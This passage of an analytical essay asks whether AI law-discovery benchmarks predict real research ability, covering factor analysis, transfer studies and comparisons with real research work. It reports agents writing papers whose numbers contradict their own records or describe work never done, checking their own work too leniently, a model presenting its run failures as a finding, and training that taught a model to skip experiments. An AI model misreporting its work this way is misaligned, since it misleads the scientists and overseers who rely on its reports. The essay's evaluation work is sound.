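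The number of abilities found depends on the method. Kearns proposed an improved analysis that accounts for model size and assumes an S-shaped relationship between ability and score. It split the dominant factor into three, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns attributes the improvement partly to including size, but the factor split in almost the same way when size was left out, so the S-shaped relationship seems responsible. When Zhu applied a similar transformation to the newer models, the first factor's share rose to about 92%, so the split may be particular to Kearns's data.

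Zhu also tested whether the four benchmarks of paid or office-like work measure something distinct from the rest, and two reasonable tests led to opposite conclusions. In the structural test, these benchmarks did not form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. In the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%.

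That improvement is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero, so the benchmarks contain some information that a single average misses. The two tests can give different results because the structural one detects a separate ability only if it is large, while even a small one can improve predictions. The advantage reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall.

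Benchmark labels do not help much in telling abilities apart. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* includes 17 benchmarks for four abilities: knowledge, reasoning, comprehension and summarisation. Except for summarisation, models' rankings on two benchmarks for the same ability often agreed no more closely than their rankings on benchmarks for different abilities. For individual knowledge and reasoning questions, a statistical model with one underlying ability predicted the answers about as well as one with two. The analysis did not remove the general factor first, so it may have missed smaller differences between the abilities.

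The same study found that a benchmark's scoring method can affect its rankings more than its subject does. In a group of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, those that used a language model as judge produced similar rankings whatever they were meant to measure. A shared scoring method cannot explain the correlation of 0.83 in SciLaws-Bench, because a program calculates its fit scores and a language model judges structure.

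### How much of the 0.83 is left

A partial correlation shows how closely two scores agree among models that are equal in some other respect, here the general factor. If *s* is the simulated score, *d* is the score on real data and *g* is the general factor, the partial correlation is

(r_sd − r_sg × r_dg) / √[(1 − r_sg²)(1 − r_dg²)],

where r_sd is the correlation between *s* and *d*, and so on.

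If each score has a correlation of 0.9 with the general factor and nothing else links them, their correlation with each other will be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The observed correlation is 0.83, so the partial correlation after controlling for the general factor would be (0.83 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about 0.1. Almost all of the agreement could come from some models being better than others at nearly everything.

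The answer depends heavily on the assumed 0.9, as the next table shows.

| Correlation of each score with the general factor | Correlation expected from the general factor alone | Partial correlation if the observed figure is 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.11 |

If law discovery is only loosely related to general ability, most of the agreement between simulated and real scores is specific to law discovery. Huang and colleagues do not report how their scores relate to a general factor. Zhu's average correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks is what we would see if each benchmark had a correlation of about 0.89 with that factor. If the simulated and real scores were also correlated with it at 0.89, the partial correlation between them would be about 0.2. This is only a rough estimate, because the leaderboard covers different models and tests.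 Fourteen models are also too few to measure a partial correlation well. Even if the general factor were known exactly, an estimate of 0.1 would have a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.6.

The memory audit in SciLaws-Bench offers a rough check on the role of general ability. Recalling formulas without data is quite different from fitting new ones to data, yet scores on the two tasks have a correlation of about 0.78 across the 14 models. Without GPT-4o-mini, which is by far the worst at both, that correlation falls to about 0.43, while the correlation between simulated and real scores stays at 0.83. This suggests that simulated scores are a better guide than recall to performance on real data, though recall is a poor substitute for a proper measure of general ability.

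### Prediction from general ability

Someone who uses the scores to choose a model might reply that none of this matters, because if general ability makes a model better at both simulated and real problems, the simulated score still predicts the real one. Zhu's results support this, since a plain average of other benchmarks predicted most of the variation in scores for office-like work. A correlation that comes from general ability is evidence for claims (a) and (b) if the models in question are similar to the ones in the study.

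But if general ability explains the whole correlation, the simulated experiments add nothing to a good set of general tests. Zhu's predictive test suggests checking this by predicting scores on real data from general benchmarks alone, then seeing whether adding the simulated score improves the prediction.

General ability is also less useful for choosing between models that are close together. If simulated and real scores follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.83 across a large group of models, the model with the higher simulated score in a random pair will also do better on real data about 81% of the time. If the two models have the same general ability and the partial correlation is 0.1, this falls to about 53%. A laboratory choosing between the leading models of the same month is closer to the second case.

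On SciLaws-Bench, Kimi K3 came fourth of 14 models on real data but tenth in the simulators. Six models scored higher than Kimi K3 in the simulators but lower on real data, which accounts for six of the 13 pairs of models that the two versions rank in opposite orders. Most of the six led Kimi K3 by about three points or less in the simulators, so a buyer who relied on those small differences would have rejected the model that did better on real data.

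The reply is also weaker for a model that owes a high simulated score to practice in simulated worlds rather than to general ability.

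## Whether gains from training carry over to other research tasks

Premise 5 is that gains from training carry over to other research tasks. For more than a century, psychologists have studied whether training on one task improves people's performance on another, and they have found that it depends a lot on how different the two tasks are.

### Near and far transfer

Transfer is near when the new task closely resembles the practised one, and far when it does not. In *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (2002), Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued that psychologists disagreed about far transfer partly because they had never agreed on what "far" meant. They proposed six dimensions for describing the distance between the setting where someone learns a skill and the setting where they use it. The table applies these dimensions to an agent that has practised finding laws in simulated worlds.

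| Dimension | New simulated worlds | Analysis of a scientific dataset | Laboratory research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field of knowledge | Same | Often different | Usually different |
| Physical setting | Same simulator | Files and a programming tool | Instruments that drift and break |
| Time | Minutes or hours | Minutes or hours | Weeks or months |
| Purpose | Answer a set question | Answer a set question | Learn something worth knowing |
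| Social setting | Alone | Alone | With colleagues and reviewers |
| Form of the task | Choose experiments, read numbers | Read tables that someone else collected | Handle materials, read images, papers and instruments |

New worlds therefore test near transfer, while laboratory research is far transfer on every dimension. Data analysis is in between. It is closer to law discovery than laboratory research is in most respects, but the agent no longer chooses the experiments.

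Barnett and Ceci also distinguish between kinds of skill. A fixed procedure, such as starting every session with widely spaced particles at rest, is less likely to be useful in other tasks than a principle, such as changing one thing at a time. Using a skill when told to is also easier than recognising that a new situation calls for it. DiscoverPhysics instructs the agent to run experiments, but in a laboratory the agent would have to recognise without being told that an experiment is needed.

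### What practice does for people

In one of their classic 1901 experiments, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had a few people practise estimating the areas of small rectangles until they had improved a great deal, and then estimate areas of a different shape or size. According to Thorndike's later summary, people improved only about 30% to 50% as much on these as on the practised rectangles. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice helps with a new task only to the extent that the new task shares specific elements with the practised one.

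Gains can carry over better when the training teaches a principle. In *All Other Things Being Equal* (1999), Zhe Chen and David Klahr taught children aged about 7 to 10 to vary one thing at a time in experiments with springs, ramps and sinking objects. Children who received an explicit explanation designed about a third of their experiments properly before it and about two thirds afterward, and they kept most of that gain when they switched to different apparatus a few days later. On a written test seven months later about unrelated subjects, such as growing plants, the older trained children did better than their untrained classmates, but the younger ones did not.

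This is encouraging for claim (c), that training gains transfer to research, because a simulated world might teach the habit of varying one thing at a time. But an adult explained to the children why the rule works, while an agent in reinforcement learning usually gets only a score.

Most other attempts to train general abilities have done worse. In *Working Memory Training in Typically Developing Children* (2017), Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined many such studies and found an average gain of 0.46 standard deviations on memory tasks like the practised ones and 0.12 on more distant skills, such as mathematics and reasoning.

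Even the small distant gains may not come from the training. Children who join a special programme get extra attention and expect to improve, so a fair test compares them with an active control group, which spends the same time on another engaging activity. Sala and Gobet's 2020 analysis of music lessons found an average benefit of about 0.2 for other abilities in studies with neither random assignment nor an active control group, but close to zero in studies with both. Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann later re-analysed the music studies and argued that a small benefit remains. In 2019, Sala, Gobet and colleagues analysed several kinds of cognitive training and estimated a far-transfer effect of zero after allowing for weak control groups and unpublished failures.

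### Why models may differ from people

Human results are only a weak reason to doubt far transfer in language models. A model can practise far more than any child could, and reinforcement learning can adjust every weight in it. It has also read a great deal about experimental method, so training might teach it to use a rule it already knows. That could transfer more widely than learning a new rule in one setting.

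Other differences make transfer less likely. A reward for correct answers strengthens whatever led to them, including tricks that work only in one simulator. Training can also damage a model's existing abilities, whereas a child who takes music lessons does not usually get worse at arithmetic.

Some of the six dimensions also apply differently to models. Time does not weaken what a model has learned, because its weights stay fixed until someone trains it again. But a change that a person would hardly notice, such as a new command format, can make a model fail. Human judgements of which tasks are similar may therefore be a poor guide to transfer in models.

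Studies of model training need an active control, even though models don't have expectations about a training programme as children do. Almost any training with tools might teach a model to issue valid commands and finish within the time limit, which would improve its results on many tasks.

### A transfer ratio

A transfer ratio expresses how much of a trained gain shows up elsewhere:

transfer ratio = (R_trained − R_control) / B,

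where B is the model's gain on the benchmark and R_trained is its gain on real research tasks. R_control is the gain on the same research tasks by a copy of the model that received an equal amount of training on something else.

Suppose that training in simulated worlds raises a model's benchmark score by 30 points and its success on real tasks by 3 points. A control copy of the model, trained for just as long on something unrelated, such as office work, improves by 2 points on the real tasks. The simulated worlds then account for only 1 point of the gain on real tasks, so the ratio of real-task gain to benchmark gain is (3 − 2) / 30, or about 0.03. Without the control, the ratio would appear to be 3 / 30, or 0.1, which is three times too high.

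Training with a low ratio can still be worthwhile, since a developer might be glad of one extra point on real tasks if simulated worlds are cheap. The ratio is also hard to measure. If the model and its control copy each attempted 200 real tasks and solved about 30% of them, the difference between them would have a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about −0.27 to 0.33. The ratio also depends on the units, because a point on an easy test may represent less progress than a point on a hard one.

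### What repeated attempts can predict

The size of B is easier to predict than the ratio. Wiemann and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to raise scores on DiscoverPhysics because models pass many more worlds in five attempts than in one. Occasional passes are useful in a common training method where the model attempts the same task several times and each attempt's value is its reward minus the group's average reward. If a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass has a value of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes the actions in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely. If all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

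The chance that a group of eight attempts contains both passes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, where p is the chance of passing on one attempt. This is about 83% for a world that the model passes one time in five, and about 8% for a world that it passes one time in a hundred.

If training made Claude Opus 4.7 pass every time in the worlds it had already passed at least once, its single-attempt score would rise from 26.4% to 50% without its solving any new worlds.

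A small model in *Openhagen Worlds* improved in roughly this pattern. It was trained to imitate its own successful attempts, along with some by stronger models. Before training, it had some success at ten of 15 kinds of simulated puzzle, and its average rose on all ten. On the other five, it gained at most one success.

None of this is evidence about transfer, because all the attempts come from the benchmark's own worlds. For example, training on Opus 4.7's successful and failed runs in the *oscillator* world could teach the model to look for slow changes before settling on a law, which would be useful in a chemistry laboratory. The training could also teach it to guess that a force varies with time, which would be useful mainly in worlds by the same designers. The gap between one attempt and five would be the same in either case, and the rise in score might be too.

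### Training on general agent tasks

The clearest measurements of transfer in models come from tasks outside science. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models in one environment at a time and tested them in all five environments: an online shop (WebShop), questions to answer with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), household chores described in text (AlfWorld) and a grid of rooms to navigate (BabyAI). The table shows how many points the larger model (7 billion weights) gained or lost.

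| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| AlfWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

The larger model gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 in the others. The smaller model gained 50.7 and 3.3. With no control subtracted, the transfer ratios are about 0.08 and 0.07. Across both models, 12 of the 40 results in new environments were worse than before training.

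The largest positive transfer fits Thorndike and Woodworth's idea of shared elements. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, and both tasks involve searching. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search box. Afterwards, it searched for the key details and picked out the relevant results.

The largest loss was on WebShop, where the score of a model trained on BabyAI fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. The score fell because BabyAI lists the available actions at every step and WebShop does not. Xi and colleagues found that the model had come to depend on the list. A law-discovery benchmark that always names the quantities an agent can vary might create a similar dependence.

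The BabyAI column also shows why a control matters. Training in BabyAI raised the score there by 21.8 points, but training in the other four environments raised it by an average of 10.6, so about half of the gain could have come from practice on other tasks. In AlfWorld, training in other environments lowered the score slightly on average, so nearly all of the 65-point gain came from practising AlfWorld.

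These were small models from 2024, and each was trained in only one environment. Gains may carry over better when training is more varied. The company DeepSeek describes a much broader training set in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), with 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments that an AI agent built. One task is to plan a three-day trip under complicated budget rules without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant. Such a plan is hard to find, but a program can easily check it. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

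DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning on these tasks alone. The model improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks, one of which involves customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, even though the training had not included the benchmarks' environments or tools. Another DeepSeek model, whose reinforcement learning covered only searching and coding, did not improve on these benchmarks.

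The second model is a partial control because it suggests that extra reinforcement learning alone was not enough. The control would be stronger if DeepSeek had stated that both models received the same amount of training. DeepSeek shows the gains only as curves and does not compare them with the gain on the practice tasks, so readers cannot calculate a transfer ratio. The transfer is also fairly near, since both the practice tasks and the benchmarks ask an agent to satisfy a request by calling software tools.

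### Training on scientific data and software

*Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* comes closer to research by training an agent on real scientific datasets. Each task has a hidden graph showing the steps of a sound analysis and which steps depend on others. The agent earns an equal share of the reward for each step it completes. The paper trains Qwen3-14B first to imitate worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. The table shows the model's results on three outside benchmarks.

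| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryBench (form hypotheses from scientific data) | 20.0 | 35.2 |
| DataSciBench (complete data-science tasks) | 32.4 | 56.2 |
| DABStep (answer questions about business data) | 12.4 | 17.8 |

The gain was smallest on business data, the test furthest from the training tasks. That test has only 450 questions, so the 95% margin of error is nearly as large as the gain. The paper concludes that the training transfers better to scientific analysis than to business analysis. Scoring during training may partly explain the difference. The agent got no credit for a turn that combined several analyses, so it learned to work in small separate steps, which a new task may not reward.

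On DataSciBench, imitation produced 14.4 points of the gain and reinforcement learning another 9.5. A developer who saw only the final score could not tell how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

All three benchmarks test data analysis, so the results do not show whether the model got better at choosing experiments or at laboratory work. The paper acknowledges that completing verified steps is only a proxy for scientific quality and does not show that an agent has discovered anything new. The study also lacks a control model given the same amount of training on unrelated tasks.

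*ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang et al., 2026) trained models on scientific software instead. It turned 27 existing programs, for subjects such as plasma physics and ocean currents, into 2,812 tasks. In nearly 90% of these, the agent has to repair deliberately broken code, and it passes if the program's scientific output is correct again. The paper reports gains on repair tasks kept out of training and on selected general benchmarks of coding, reasoning and knowledge.

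They interpret this as evidence that scientific experience improves broader abilities. But repairing scientific code is mostly programming, so gains in coding are transfer to a closely related skill. A control model trained on ordinary software might have gained as much. Repairing a program also differs from discovery because the correct behaviour is already known.

### Training in simulated laboratories

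The most relevant experiments are in *Openhagen Worlds*, by Alexander Boesgaard Lorup. Its simulated puzzles include finding a hidden law, locating a fault in a circuit, and identifying one contaminated sample among many using a few pooled tests. Lorup trained a model with 9 billion weights on 12 of the 15 kinds of puzzle, and later added other simulated tasks, including some in physics and chemistry. Lorup left the other three kinds out of training, though each was closely related to a kind the model had trained on.

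| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 12 practised kinds of puzzle | 9.0% | 14.8% |
| 3 unpractised kinds of puzzle | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (198 difficult science questions) | 155 correct | 156 correct |

The model gained at least as much on the unpractised puzzles as on the practised ones, which suggests strong near transfer, but the gain came from only two of the three unpractised kinds. One of these, finding a counterfeit coin by weighing, is much like finding a contaminated sample by pooled testing. The model never solved the third kind, so a different choice of puzzles could easily have changed the average.

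Part of the improvement also came from learning to give valid commands, which has little to do with science. Before training, 9% of the model's attempts across all the tests ended because it failed to give a valid command, and training cut this to 1.6%. This change accounted for most of the gain on the contaminated-sample puzzle, which improved more than any other. An active control that practiced the same command format would have separated this effect from better reasoning.

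Variety in the training tasks may have helped here too. After an early phase of training on the 12 kinds of puzzle alone, success on the unpractised kinds had fallen slightly, to 6.5%. It rose to 16.7% after a second phase with a wider range of tasks, but that phase also added examples from stronger models, so variety may not be the cause.

A score can hide a change in how the model reaches its answers. Some of the puzzles require the agent to intervene in a system to find out what causes what. The model's success on these hardly changed after training, but on questions about the joint effect of two causes, the share of attempts in which it answered without intervening rose from 5 of 23 to 19 of 24. A guess from passive observation is sometimes close enough to count as correct, and the training program kept every successful attempt. The training worlds were built to teach experimentation,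 but the model learned to skip it on these questions. Lorup recommends checking how the model reached an answer before using the attempt for training.

Lorup also trained the same model by reinforcement learning on a simulated laboratory task. The agent reads a scientist's claim and data, plans a replication within a budget, analyses the results and decides whether the claim holds. After training on 384 instances of this task, its success rate on new instances rose from 22% to 72%. On a different laboratory task, deciding whether two methods of measuring patient samples are interchangeable, its success rate went from 14% to 12.5%.

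Both tasks require the agent to plan measurements, analyse data with statistical tools and follow a stated decision rule. A 50-point gain on the replication task still brought no detectable gain on comparing methods. When Lorup replaced a third of the replication practice with practice on comparing methods, success on the comparison task rose to 33%, so the model could learn it. The comparison test had only eight worlds and Lorup ran each kind of training once, so modest transfer could have gone unnoticed.

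After this training, the model beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model, on the replication task, where Flash solved at most 45% under the same limits on output length. On a broader test of laboratory data analysis, with looser limits, Flash scored 85% and the trained model 61%. The looser limits explain some of the reversal, since Flash benefits from writing at length. A buyer who looked only at the replication score would still have chosen the worse model for the broader work.

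The next table gives transfer ratios for the studies that report both gains, with no control subtracted.

| Study and model | Gain on practised tasks | Gain on other tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, 3 billion weights | 50.7 | 3.3 | 0.07 |
| Xi and colleagues, 7 billion weights | 41.5 | 3.4 | 0.08 |
| *Openhagen Worlds*, replication practice | 50.0 | −1.6 | −0.03 |
| *Openhagen Worlds*, puzzles, 9 billion weights | 5.9 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
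| *Openhagen Worlds*, puzzles, 27 billion weights | 1.9 | 12.0 | 6.3 |

The ratio of 6.3 comes from a separate run with a larger model. That model's gain on the practised puzzles was too small to distinguish from zero, and dividing by it makes the ratio almost meaningless. The three ratios based on large gains on the practised puzzles are more informative, and all are below 0.1.

### Written lessons

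Chandra and colleagues also tested whether their written lessons carry over to new puzzles. An agent adapted lessons from three easier physics puzzles to a harder one, which requires dropping a ball onto a catapult so that another ball lands in a basket. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11% of the catapult puzzles without lessons and 44% with the adapted ones. It solved 83% with lessons from practice on the catapult itself, so lessons from other puzzles brought a little under half of the benefit.

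On another puzzle, Chandra and colleagues included something close to an active control by also giving the model lessons of similar length from the wrong puzzle. The model solved 50% with the right lessons, 12% with none and 9% with the wrong ones. The benefit therefore came from the content of the lessons rather than from the extra text.

This rate of transfer is much higher than most of the trained models achieved. Like the explanations that Chen and Klahr gave to children, written lessons state a principle and when to use it. When the agent adapted the lessons, it also removed details that applied only to the original puzzles. But the puzzles all take place in one simulator and use the same tools, so this is near transfer.

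### The missing test

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a model on simulated law discovery and then tested it on real research. *Openhagen Worlds* comes closest, since its training puzzles include finding a hidden law. The test least like those puzzles is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 exam questions with known answers. After training, the model answered one more question correctly, which suggests that the training did not harm its general scientific knowledge. But the exam does not test whether the model has become better at planning an experiment or interpreting a surprising result.

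The studies give developers some reason to expect gains on tasks that share specific steps with the practised ones, particularly if the training is varied. They give much less reason to expect gains in a laboratory, which differs from a simulated world on all six of Barnett and Ceci's dimensions. A developer whose agent gains 30 points from training on simulated worlds can measure B precisely, but so far has no measured value for the numerator of the transfer ratio.

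## Whether benchmark scores predict results in real research

Premise 6 is that scores predict research results that experts accept. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared law-discovery scores with such results. However, researchers have made similar comparisons for other benchmarks, and law-discovery scores can now be compared with AI's discoveries in mathematics.

### What counts as a research result

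Psychologists use the term "criterion" for the outcome outside a test that its score should predict. For the employer with the block-moving test, the criterion is good work. Science has several possible criteria, but each has flaws and they can conflict.

Counting papers is a simple but weak way to measure research, because agents can now produce papers easily. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each write 15 follow-ups to existing scientific papers, taking about 14 hours per follow-up on average. Counting papers would give every agent the same score, although 114 of the 135 follow-ups failed a check for honesty.

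Expert ratings are a better guide to quality, but they depend on what the expert sees. Lee and colleagues cite work by Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang, who found that the apparent novelty of language models' ideas largely disappeared once someone carried them out. An expert who reads only the finished paper may also miss that an experiment never took place.

A replicated finding is stronger evidence, but replication can take years. Anthropic upgraded its Opus and Sonnet models eight times between February and September 2026. At that rate, few people would still be using a model by the time replications of its findings were finished.

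Time saved is quicker to measure, but a fair comparison needs a randomised trial. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) describes trials with low adoption or few participants. In one large trial, only 44% of the developers at one company who were given an AI coding tool had adopted it after 29 weeks. Another trial, which timed people on real tasks, had 16 participants. Time saved also does not show whether the work was worth doing.

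Any of these criteria can make a good test look bad. If luck causes half the variation in research results, even a perfect measure of ability will correlate with those results at only √0.5, or about 0.71. If every agent fails, or nearly every agent succeeds, the results hardly vary, so no score can predict them.

### From questions to simulated projects

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested whether common-sense benchmarks predict performance on other tasks that should require common sense. They gave 23 open models four well-known benchmarks and eight other tasks, such as working out what a character in a story wrongly believes. When predictions already used each model's size and its results on unrelated tests, adding the benchmark scores consistently improved them for only a few of the eight tasks.

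Gevers and Daelemans also tried corrected versions of the benchmarks, which mostly ranked the models in the same order as the originals and predicted performance on the other tasks no better. Correcting the faulty rubrics in DiscoverPhysics would make its scores fairer, but the scores might not predict research results any better.

Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) made a comparison closer to research in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*. Scientists broke real projects into 43 kinds of problem, such as predicting the product of a chemical reaction, and wrote or collected 1,125 questions about them. Song's team then had models work on eight whole projects. In each round, a model proposed something, such as a molecule. A program calculated how good the proposal was, and the model used the result to make its next one.

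The table gives Song and colleagues' own assessment of how the leading models did.

| Project | Related questions | Project result |
|---|---|---|
| Organic molecules, gene editing, protein design, crystal design, finding equations from data | Good | Good |
| A physics problem about interacting magnetic spins | Poor | Poor for most models |
| Metal complexes (a metal atom with other molecules attached) | Poor | Good |
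| Planning how to synthesise a molecule | Good | Poor |

Question scores correctly predicted whether the result would be good for six of the eight projects, the same number as always predicting a good result.

The two exceptions have plausible explanations. On ten questions about the properties of metal complexes, four leading models averaged 2.5 correct answers, but in the project, three of them needed fewer than 100 proposals to find the best of 1.37 million complexes. They got a calculated result after every round, so they only had to judge which direction to search in. GPT-5 scored 85% on the synthesis questions, but in the project it did worse than the older GPT-4o, which came first. Planning a synthesis leaves less room for error, because one invalid step ruins the whole route.

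Higher average scores did not reliably identify the better model for a given project. GPT-5 averaged 65.8% on the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 63.7% and DeepSeek-R1 60.0%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*. But DeepSeek-R1 was among the top two on nearly every project where reasoning helped, including finding equations from data, the project most like law discovery. Song and colleagues found that no model led on all eight projects.

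These models date from 2025, so their failures are a poor guide to what current models can do. The projects are also quite similar to tests, since a program calculates the result of every proposal. Even so, question scores only roughly predicted which model would do best on the projects.

### Papers on open problems

*Into the Unknown* is closer to real research because nobody knows the answers to its questions. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. One is to determine how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. All the experiments run on computers. The agent receives the original paper, its code and data, and a full list of the conditions the new paper must meet. It can search the internet, has no time limit, and can return to its work up to five times.

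The conditions cover honesty (such as whether every reported number matches the experiment's records), completeness, and scientific success. No paper met all of them. The next table shows how close each agent came.

| Agent | Honesty conditions met | Other conditions met | Papers meeting every honesty condition, of 15 | Papers meeting at least 90% of the conditions for scientific success, of 15 |
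|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 67% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 53% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 52% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 44% | 0 | 0 |

The score of zero out of 135 makes the agents look worse than they were, because a paper fails if it misses a single condition. In 128 papers, some of the required files or records were inadequate, such as a dated plan written before the experiments. This makes a paper harder to trust, but its result can still be good. It is more telling that 83 papers missed the scientific targets. Nobody had carried out these follow-ups before, so there is no record of how many conditions a human team would meet.

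In 90 papers, the text did not match the code. In 85, the reported numbers contradicted the agent's own records, and 68 reported work that the agent had not completed.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58 of them. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four methods at two settings but left one setting out of its schedule. It then wrote a program that checked for completeness against the same schedule. The program reported that all 41 runs had finished, and the agent never noticed the four missing ones.

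Because no paper passed, the headline result cannot show whether benchmark scores predict success. The share of conditions met varies much more, and its top rankings match those on general benchmarks fairly well. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place in October on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They also came first and second on the share of conditions met, which gives some support to claim (a), that a model with a high score is good at research.

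Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific tasks, predicted research results less well in one comparison. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within about two points of each other on it, and their papers met similar shares of the scientific and completeness conditions. But six of Sol's papers passed the honesty check, while none of Fable 5's did. That difference would probably matter more than two points on the benchmark to a scientist who has to rely on the results.

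GPT-6 Astra, which came first, was also the judge. Lee and colleagues compared its verdicts with scientists' criticisms of papers by three other agents. The verdicts matched the criticisms completely on whether a paper had achieved what the scientist asked for. On scientific quality and impact, they matched about 69% of the criticisms that the conditions covered. The comparison included none of Astra's own papers, so it does not show whether Astra scored those too generously.

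### Work inside research organisations

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch grades tasks such as planning a research project or designing a graphic. The graders use the same list of requirements as they would for an employee, and a score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, and an employee would have had to redo or revise every piece of work.

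In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A scientist who knew only that Astra met most of the requirements would not expect a mistake that undermines the main conclusion.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the successors to both leaders. None reached the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two had roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index did not predict this gap.

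The 17-point gap is large but comes from few tasks, and the October round had only 11. If the November round had the same number, and the gap had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the 95% margin of error on the average gap would also be about 17 points.

The index may also average away a real difference between models in a particular field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee splits the index by field for an earlier pair of models. Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led by three points in software. An index for the relevant field could therefore be a better guide than the combined one.

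No model met the standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch chooses tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If a test drops each task once models can do it, models will always seem unable to do the job.

OpenAI has much more data on real use, from its own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, measures how coding agents are changing research at the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help:

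| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also differed by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. That 54-point gap is more than twice the improvement on two-to-four-hour tasks since March. A single score for "AI research" would be far from the actual rate for at least one of these jobs.

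The success rate has risen since March, as benchmark scores did over the same months, which fits claim (b), that rising scores show rising research ability. But researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, so the success rate could rise without any improvement in the models if researchers have learned which tasks agents handle well. In September, OpenAI also cautioned in an earlier *Research acceleration* (2026) report that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such measures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

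### An enforced change of model

People usually choose which model to use, so any difference in their output may come from the people or the tasks rather than the model. Hua found a case where users had no choice. On June 12, 2026, a US export control order cut off all access to Claude Fable 5, three days after its release, and access returned on July 1. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems.

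Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5. The outcome was the merge rate, the share of proposed code changes that became part of a project within a week. Hua compared the Fable 5 users' merge rate with and without the model, then subtracted any change in the other group's rate over the same period. For example, if the Fable 5 users' rate was three points higher when they had the model, and the other group's rate was two points higher on those same days, the estimated effect would be one point.

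The actual estimate was 1.4 points (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3). Hua also studied developers who switched models at five ordinary upgrades that raised SWE-Bench Pro scores by 5 to 18 points. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to 0.2).

The effect was almost certain to be small because developers were already merging nearly all their changes. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users merged 92.7% of their changes within a week, so a better model could raise that rate by at most 7.3 percentage points. The estimated gain of 1.4 points would be about a fifth of that maximum, and the top of the interval would be well over half. The ordinary upgrades leave less room for a benefit, but those developers chose when to switch.

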